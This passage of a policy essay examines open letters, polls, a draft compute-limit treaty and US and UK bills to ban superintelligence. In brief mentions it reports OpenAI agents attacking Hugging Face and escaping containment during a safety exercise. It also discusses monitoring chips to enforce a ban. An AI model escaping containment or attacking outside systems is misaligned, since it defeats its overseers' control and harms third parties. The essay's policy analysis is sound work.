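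The organisers kept the text short because they thought experts found it difficult to voice concern about the worst risks, and they hoped to create "common knowledge" of how many shared it. The statement served that purpose very well, since after May 2023 nobody could credibly describe extinction risk as a worry only of people outside the field. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went further than the statement. In it, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, called for guardrails, new institutions and an international effort on the scale of nuclear diplomacy, but the signatories had endorsed only the one-sentence statement. The center confirmed each signatory by email or personal contact, so the list is more reliable than the pause letter's first one.

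### A prohibition with two lifting conditions

The Future of Life Institute launched the Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025, the date of Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The institute's index of open letters instead lists 22 September, and its launch announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), now shows a republication date of 27 March 2026.

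A short preamble cites many leading AI companies' stated goal of building superintelligence within ten years as grounds for concern. The signatories were responding to announcements like those Altman and Zuckerberg had made that year. They included Hinton, Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff Mike Mullen, and evangelical leaders. Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, also signed.

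The 2025 statement would keep the prohibition in place until scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". It does not specify who would decide that scientists agree, how large a majority counts as strong, or which country's public has to be asked. Asilomar's Principle 23 was just as vague, which helped developers because they could carry on regardless. The 2025 statement's vagueness works against them because they would have to wait until somebody showed that both conditions had been met.

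Stuart Russell, who signed, described the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but simply a requirement for adequate safety measures for a technology whose own developers think it might cause human extinction. This describes the first condition fairly, but the second goes further, since the public could refuse a superintelligence that every scientist considered safe. The proposal is still a conditional prohibition, because nobody may build a superintelligence until both conditions are met.

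Signatories also disagreed about whether the conditions should eventually lead to superintelligence. Bengio spoke of what scientists must work out "to safely advance toward superintelligence". Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, called creating superintelligent machines immoral and "completely unnecessary". The wording, like that of Principle 23, was compatible with both views.

The definition of superintelligence also varies. The preamble describes AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while Hardin's announcement describes AI that outperforms all humans at "most" of them. A system could meet the second definition years before the first. Press coverage blurred the definition further. SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) reported that the signatories wanted to suspend AGI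 development, a considerably larger demand.

Three objections to halting AI bear on the statement:

- **Lost benefits.** Altman and Zuckerberg expect superintelligence to speed up science and give people more power over their lives. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, replied that people want powerful tools for science and medicine, which don't require a smarter-than-human machine designed to replace them. This is convincing for a narrow problem like reading scans, and less so for research that draws on many fields at once.
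- **China.** Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports a long-held belief that a pause would hand China the advantage. Some experts answer with a deal modelled on nuclear arms control, under which each side accepts limits and can check on the other. The statement does not ask any country to stop alone, but it has no plan for checking either.
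- **Feasibility.** Amodei, as noted, considers a general halt unworkable. The 2025 signatories offered no enforcement scheme, and left that to the people drafting treaties.

### Who signed what

The table shows where eight prominent people stood when each text came out. For Asilomar, it records who spoke at the meeting, not who signed the principles. An empty cell means the person's position is unconfirmed.

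| | Asilomar, 2017 | Pause letter, 2023 | Extinction statement, 2023 | Superintelligence statement, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Spoke | No | Yes | No |
| Dario Amodei | Spoke | | Yes | No |
| Demis Hassabis | Spoke | No | Yes | |
| Elon Musk | Spoke | Yes | No | No |
| Yann LeCun | Spoke | | No | |
| Geoffrey Hinton | | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yoshua Bengio | | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stuart Russell | | Yes | Yes | Yes |

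Altman and Amodei signed the warning about extinction but not the text that would have stopped their companies. Musk, by contrast, signed the call for a pause in 2023 but not the extinction warning. By October 2025 he had his own AI company, xAI, and Futurism's *Steves Unite* listed him among the notable absentees. Suleyman, by then at Microsoft and weeks away from announcing his superintelligence team, was another. A person can sincerely believe both that AI might kill everyone and that a prohibition would fail, so these choices do not necessarily reflect self-interest.

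A missing name in the table is weak evidence of someone's views. Hinton skipped the pause letter and signed the next two, but this doesn't necessarily show a change of mind. In March 2023 he still worked at Google and, as Fortune noted, was holding back from criticising any company until he left.

The names of the signatories are more informative than the totals. The institute's page gives 31,810 signatures for the pause letter. For the superintelligence statement, successive versions of the institute's pages give 71,390, then 106,385, then 134,015, and the first figure already included 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. These totals do not show that support for limits has quadrupled since 2023, because anyone could sign, the counts grow for as long as the lists stay open, and Prince Harry publicised the second text.

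*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement from 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It did not yet ask anyone to slow down. The signatories wanted the option of a pause, but Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

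Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. A copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved on 28 July by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The list is a poor guide to how opinion differs between companies, because almost half the signatories worked at Anthropic, whose chief executive had signed, and 267 stayed anonymous.

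The timing also mattered, because OpenAI had disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face a week earlier. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said that the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own training and that developers "may have to pace the rate of AI development". The employees wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The Future of Life Institute had guessed much the same about the labs in 2023, and now more than a thousand people who worked in them were saying it.

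### What Americans told pollsters

A pollster chooses whom to ask, which removes much of the self-selection that makes petitions hard to interpret. It leaves the problem of what to ask. The institute released a survey of 2,000 US adults alongside its 2025 statement, conducted between 29 September and 5 October. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), respondents first read short descriptions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI. The main results were these:

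- 64% thought that developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it.
- 57% took the same view of expert-level AI, made up of 40% who wanted a halt until it is proven safe and 17% who wanted it never built.
- 73% favoured "slow, heavily regulated" development, and 12% opposed strong regulation.
- 5% wanted development "as quickly as possible", the answer that the institute calls support for the unregulated status quo.

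The question behind the 64% figure covered only one of the statement's two conditions, leaving out public buy-in. The figure is often taken as support for the statement, but it also includes people who would never lift the prohibition. The small gap between 64% and 57% suggests that respondents distinguished much less between AGI and superintelligence than the statement does.

Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said at the launch that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence" and that experts wanted a ban. He got 95% by subtracting the 5% who wanted superhuman AI as fast as possible, but the poll doesn't show that everyone else opposed a race. If 64% wanted superhuman AI held back or never built, the other 31% gave some other answer. They may have favoured steady development under regulation, or had no opinion. Someone who wants careful rules may also want the United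 States to get there before China, which means wanting a race, though not a reckless one.

An earlier survey shows how this kind of subtraction can mislead. The Sentience Institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that in 2023, 49% of Americans thought AI development was too fast, 30% were content with the pace, 19% were unsure and only 2.5% thought it was too slow. Tegmark's method would have put the share who wanted slower development at 97.5% instead of 49%. The later poll supports the more modest claim that about two-thirds of Americans would hold back superhuman AI at least until it is proven safe, and that very few want it developed as fast as possible.

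Tegmark's remark about experts has weaker support. Hinton, Bengio and Russell are among the most respected researchers in the field, but a list of people who chose to sign cannot show what share of AI researchers agree with them. The employees who signed in 2026 are also experts, and they asked for something much milder.

Other pollsters' results point in the same general direction as the institute's but are less lopsided. Public First, which surveys Americans repeatedly, found that 23% thought trying to create a superintelligence was a good idea, more than four times the 5% who chose maximum speed. In the same survey, 44% had not known that leading AI labs were trying to do this, so many respondents were forming an opinion on the spot. The institute's report also cites three polls by other organizations from spring 2025. Quinnipiac University found that 69% thought the government was doing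 too little to regulate AI, and that 44% expected AI to do more harm than good, while 38% expected more good than harm. In a Pew study, 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop AI responsibly. YouGov found that 37% were concerned that AI could end the human race.

That last figure looks low compared with the 61% of Americans who believed that AI threatens humanity's future, according to the Center for AI Safety's press release two years earlier. Opinion may have softened, but threatening humanity's future is also a much broader idea than ending the human race. Wording made a similar difference in 2023, when a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found that 72% favoured slowing AI down, while 49% in the Sentience Institute's survey thought it was moving too fast.

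Respondents can also back several kinds of restraint at once. In the 2025 poll, 64% supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe and 73% supported slow, regulated development, so at least 37% must have supported both. A legislator could cite these same people in support of either a prohibition or a licensing law.

The Future of Life Institute polled again in February 2026, this time asking 1,004 likely voters to choose between pairs of opposing statements. In *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026), it reports that more than eight in ten backed human oversight and rejected "fast-and-loose development". Paired statements push people with mixed feelings to one side or the other, and few people would choose an option described as "loose".

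The institute's 2025 survey, which it believed was the first large public one specifically on AGI and superintelligence, came after a survey by the AI Policy Institute and YouGov. *A recent poll reveals that 63% of Americans believe AI regulation should actively prevent superintelligent AI* describes that earlier survey, whose result was almost identical to the 64%. Americans supported AI regulation in general as early as April 2017, a few months after Asilomar, when Morning Consult polled 2,200 of them. *Poll Shows Strong Support for AI Regulation* (Scherer, 2017) reports that 71% supported national regulation and 67% international regulation. The questions differ too much for an exact comparison with the 73% of 2025, but the results give no sign that the public was once relaxed about AI and later became alarmed.

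## Draft treaties and bills to prohibit superintelligence

Within a year of the 2025 superintelligence statement, researchers had drafted a treaty to prohibit superintelligence, and legislators had introduced bills in Washington and London. A treaty or criminal law against superintelligence has to specify how to recognise it, who will look for it and who can lift the ban.

Campaigners' wording first reached Congress as quotations in a March 2026 proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, to halt the construction of AI data centres. The findings in his office's *AI Data Center Moratorium* quote both the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 statement.

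### A treaty built on counting chips

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, proposed a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The institute's leading figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. Scher and colleagues thought even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt.

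The United States and China would lead a coalition, run it through an Executive Council and press other countries to join. The central rule limits training compute, counted as the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, nobody could train a model at all.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers would need approval, and inspectors would monitor the run and check that it used only approved methods.
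- Below 10²², developers would need no approval.

These limits are low enough to prevent anyone from training another model on the scale of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which Scher and colleagues estimated took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using the models they already had. Nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and the drafters considered a limit set too high far worse than one set too low.

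To check compliance, governments would first find the world's existing AI chips, using supply-chain records, power consumption, intelligence agencies and surprise inspections. They would track new chips from the factory and have inspectors confirm what the chips were doing. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their peak speed of roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second each, they would pass 10²² operations, the threshold for approval, in about two weeks, but would need four years to reach 10²⁴, the threshold for the ban. A small hidden cluster could therefore evade the approval rule fairly easily, but not the ban.

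Better algorithms would undermine these limits on computation. The drafters use an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and inspectors would not be monitoring work of that size. A single invention can also bring years of progress at once. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the number of operations needed about sevenfold.

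For this reason the treaty would also restrict research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea", but consider it unavoidable here. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. The coalition would start with export controls and sanctions against countries that refused to join, and could escalate to "other means at their disposal", which could include sabotage or force.

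The drafters knew that no government was ready to prohibit superintelligence. They proposed starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding restrictions as political will grew, as countries have usually done with arms control. But they warned that with every year of delay, more chips spread around the world and become harder to find, so the gradual approach, though more politically realistic, would make the restrictions harder to enforce.

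The halt could last decades. Scher and colleagues suggest ending it once alignment researchers have a record of success over several years, experts agree that the methods work on superintelligence, and the world has strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to build superintelligence. Their list does not include strong public buy-in, the second condition in the 2025 statement. They accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but think it might not be enough.

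They acknowledge that the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. Governments could also abuse the monitoring. The treaty might fail, because existing chips would survive and a country that broke out of the treaty could move quickly. Leaders who suspected a secret project elsewhere might decide to abandon the treaty and build superintelligence themselves.

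### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced their bill on 3 September 2026. The announcement from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, presents the bill as a way to stop "AI oligarchs" from building machines that people cannot control. It also cites the recent attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment in that attack, during a safety exercise.

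The bill, introduced on 23 September, would permanently prohibit superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the pause would cover systems trained on 10²⁵ or more operations. That threshold is ten times the treaty's limit and would exclude DeepSeek-R1.

The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), they would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release. This condition for ending the pause is easier to verify than scientific consensus, but it is weaker evidence of safety. A president who disliked the pause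 could staff the department quickly and have it write lenient rules.

The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their life, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, compares these prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the summary calls "the corporate death penalty". The United States would also seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world.

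Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, an OpenAI safety researcher, as saying that superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". The bill is not law, and Cappelletti thought it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group that wants an enforceable deal with China, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach".

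### One system, several definitions

The draft treaties and bills differ on what counts as a superintelligence. Some would include a system that does almost any desk job about as well as an experienced professional and is better than every living person at mathematics and programming, but negotiates only competently and writes mediocre novels. Others would not.

| Definition | Standard of ability | Range of tasks | Covers the example? |
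|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2003 | Vastly outperforms "the best human brains" | "practically every field" | No |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Significantly outperforms all humans | "essentially all" cognitive tasks | No |
| Treaty draft, 2025 | "substantially smarter than humans" | "all cognitive tasks" | No |
| US bill, summary of 3 September 2026 | "match or exceed human cognitive performance" | "a broad range of domains or tasks" | Yes |
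| US bill, as reported on introduction | Exceeds human performance | Most domains or tasks | Unclear |

The first three definitions exclude the system because it is no better than a good professional at most things. The treaty would still forbid training it with more than 10²⁴ operations, because its drafters wanted to stop before AI could automate AI research, which they expected to happen before superintelligence.

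The words "match or exceed" in the sponsors' summary easily cover the example system. They describe AGI, and arguably models already on sale. The summary also covers a system that "can easily be modified" to reach that level, so a developer could not avoid the prohibition by leaving the last step undone. Press accounts of the introduced bill describe a higher threshold. Stan writes of a system that "beats" human performance, and Cappelletti of one that "exceeds" human ability. It is still unclear which humans the system would have to outperform. The example system beats an average adult at most desk work but only equals a professional.

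Broad wording does less harm in a law that only requires testing. Under an earlier Senate bill, described in Legisletter's *S. 2938*, officials would assess systems that match or exceed human cognition across most domains. A company covered by mistake would have to undergo an evaluation, whereas under the Sanders and Casar bill its staff could go to prison.

The US bill's second definition covers AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This gets closer to the danger and avoids arguments about whether AI can match human novelists. But a regulator could not safely test for this ability by letting a system try to overthrow a government, so it would have to rely on warning signs in weaker systems.

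### Warning signs and self-improvement

The US bill lists six such signs, which it calls superintelligence precursor characteristics, and bans any system that shows even one. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the first as "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. The others include a system's capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify its own functions.

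Del Schlangen objected in his Reason article that this would outlaw the leading companies' current models. He had good evidence, because the sponsors themselves claimed in a September press release that existing models could hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI". So although Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, the list of precursors might permanently ban some systems that the pause would only have delayed. Schlangen also noted that the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as deliberate violations.

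In November Casar proposed starting with a smaller bill, one against recursive self-improvement (RSI). He posted "Ban RSI" the day after the nonprofit evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's contribution to the research. Casar told an interviewer that the "skinny bill" would be an important priority in the next Congress and might attract Republicans.

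When asked how it would work, Casar pointed back to the September bill. Reason notes that the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it. If Casar moved the first precursor into a separate bill, the text would be much shorter but would still ban the best existing models. A narrower bill would have to regulate how developers use AI in research rather than what their AI can do.

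Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a British bill to ban superintelligence in September 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. The campaign group ControlAI had drafted it with the help of a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The draft text, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, makes it a crime to pursue automated AI research in which AI shapes the aims or methods, unless a person approves them before each material stage. This is close to Altman's 2015 suggestion that humans approve each round of self-improvement. A company could still use AI heavily in its research if people kept making the decisions, although clicking through an approval in seconds might also satisfy the wording.

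ControlAI's draft defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it is able to neutralise, evade or subvert the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. The definition does not compare machines with people. The draft would require the Home Secretary to specify four skills as warning signs: attacking computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology. Each skill would count only if the AI could use it without meaningful human direction.

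Under the draft, individuals could get life imprisonment for developing superintelligence, and companies could be fined £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Neither good intentions nor following a voluntary safety code would be a defence. Work designed to produce a material improvement in one of the four skills would count as helping to develop superintelligence, so a firm that trained a model to break into its clients' networks and find the weak points could be at serious risk of prosecution.

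The offences cover only work done in the United Kingdom. Ministers would also have to seek a worldwide ban and hold at least one ministerial meeting on it every six months. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that the government would not support the bill but was exploring narrower measures on national security. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) explains that bills without government backing usually have little chance of passing, and that MPs often propose them to draw attention to an issue. The treaty and both bills are good evidence that some researchers and legislators will put their names to detailed prohibitions with heavy penalties, but not that any government intends to adopt one.

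### Whether a prohibition could work

Many critics doubt that anyone can fix the line between AGI and superintelligence in advance. Tests of ability come too late, since developers can only run them on a system that already exists. Regulators can measure compute beforehand, but it is a rough guide to ability and gets rougher each year as algorithms improve. Precursor skills appear early enough to act on, but in models that people find useful. Scher and colleagues answer that if nobody can predict the point at which AI becomes dangerous, the limit should be well below it. This is a workable reply to the charge that a ban cannot be defined. However, such a limit would also block some AI that would have turned out to be harmless, so the word "superintelligence" in a bill's title would be rather misleading about what the bill would stop.

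OpenAI objected in 2023 that stopping the development of superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime. The draft treaty would monitor chips, which are expensive, specialised and needed in their thousands for frontier training. Its drafters point out that governments already inspect nuclear facilities and restrict nuclear research. The British draft would keep inspectors out of private homes. But monitoring chips is enough only while frontier AI needs a lot of them. Scher and colleagues agree that if algorithms kept improving, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they consider monitoring those computers morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. They therefore propose restricting research, which would mean keeping track of researchers.

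They also warned that once somebody had trained an AI able to automate much of AI development, governments would have to control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones, and that this would be more invasive. METR's estimate suggests that the world is at least approaching that point. OpenAI's objection is therefore stronger against a ban adopted now than it was against one adopted in 2025, and it will probably get stronger.

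The treaty's drafters partly agree with the critics about whether rivals would comply. They estimated in 2025 that an American pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a deal between the two countries without global enforcement might gain a couple of years. This is a problem for Sanders and Casar, whose pause would start before any agreement. Casar acknowledged that people in the industry had objected to this, and replied that no other industry is allowed to set its rules according to its own tolerance for risk. His reply is a fair argument for regulation, but it does not address competition from China. President Trump had made the opposing case, that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", at the United Nations the day before the bill came out.

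Sobel rejected that premise in PoliticsHome, arguing that a superintelligence would be "a threat actor in its own right", dangerous to the country that built it, rather than a weapon its owner could use. If Chinese and American leaders both believed this, each side would have a selfish reason to stop, and inspections would mainly have to reassure each about the other. But if either side thought it could control a superintelligence, it would have a strong incentive to cheat.

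Export controls may not help secure an agreement with China. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* examined Amodei's plan to combine the two, and argued that the more China expects the controls to hold it back in the long run, the less reason it has to make a deal. Sanders and Casar also want both, so the same problem applies to their bill. LawAI suggests offering to remove the controls as part of the deal.

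The last dispute is over lost benefits. Casar said he was excited about medical breakthroughs, and Scher and colleagues would exempt self-driving cars and other specialised systems and let people keep using existing models. These exemptions would keep many of AI's benefits, but not those that only a superintelligence could provide. Bostrom's old worry about people who die waiting for such benefits matters if a halt lasts decades.

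A 10% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths. About 60 million people die each year, so if superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths, delaying it by a little over thirteen years would result in roughly as many deaths. That assumption strongly favors superintelligence, but the calculation also favors the treaty by assuming that a delay would remove the whole risk. It leaves out future generations, who would lose everything in an extinction and comparatively little from a delay. Someone who counts them fully can justify a very long halt even at a much lower risk, while someone who counts only people now alive may want a shorter halt than the treaty's drafters intended.
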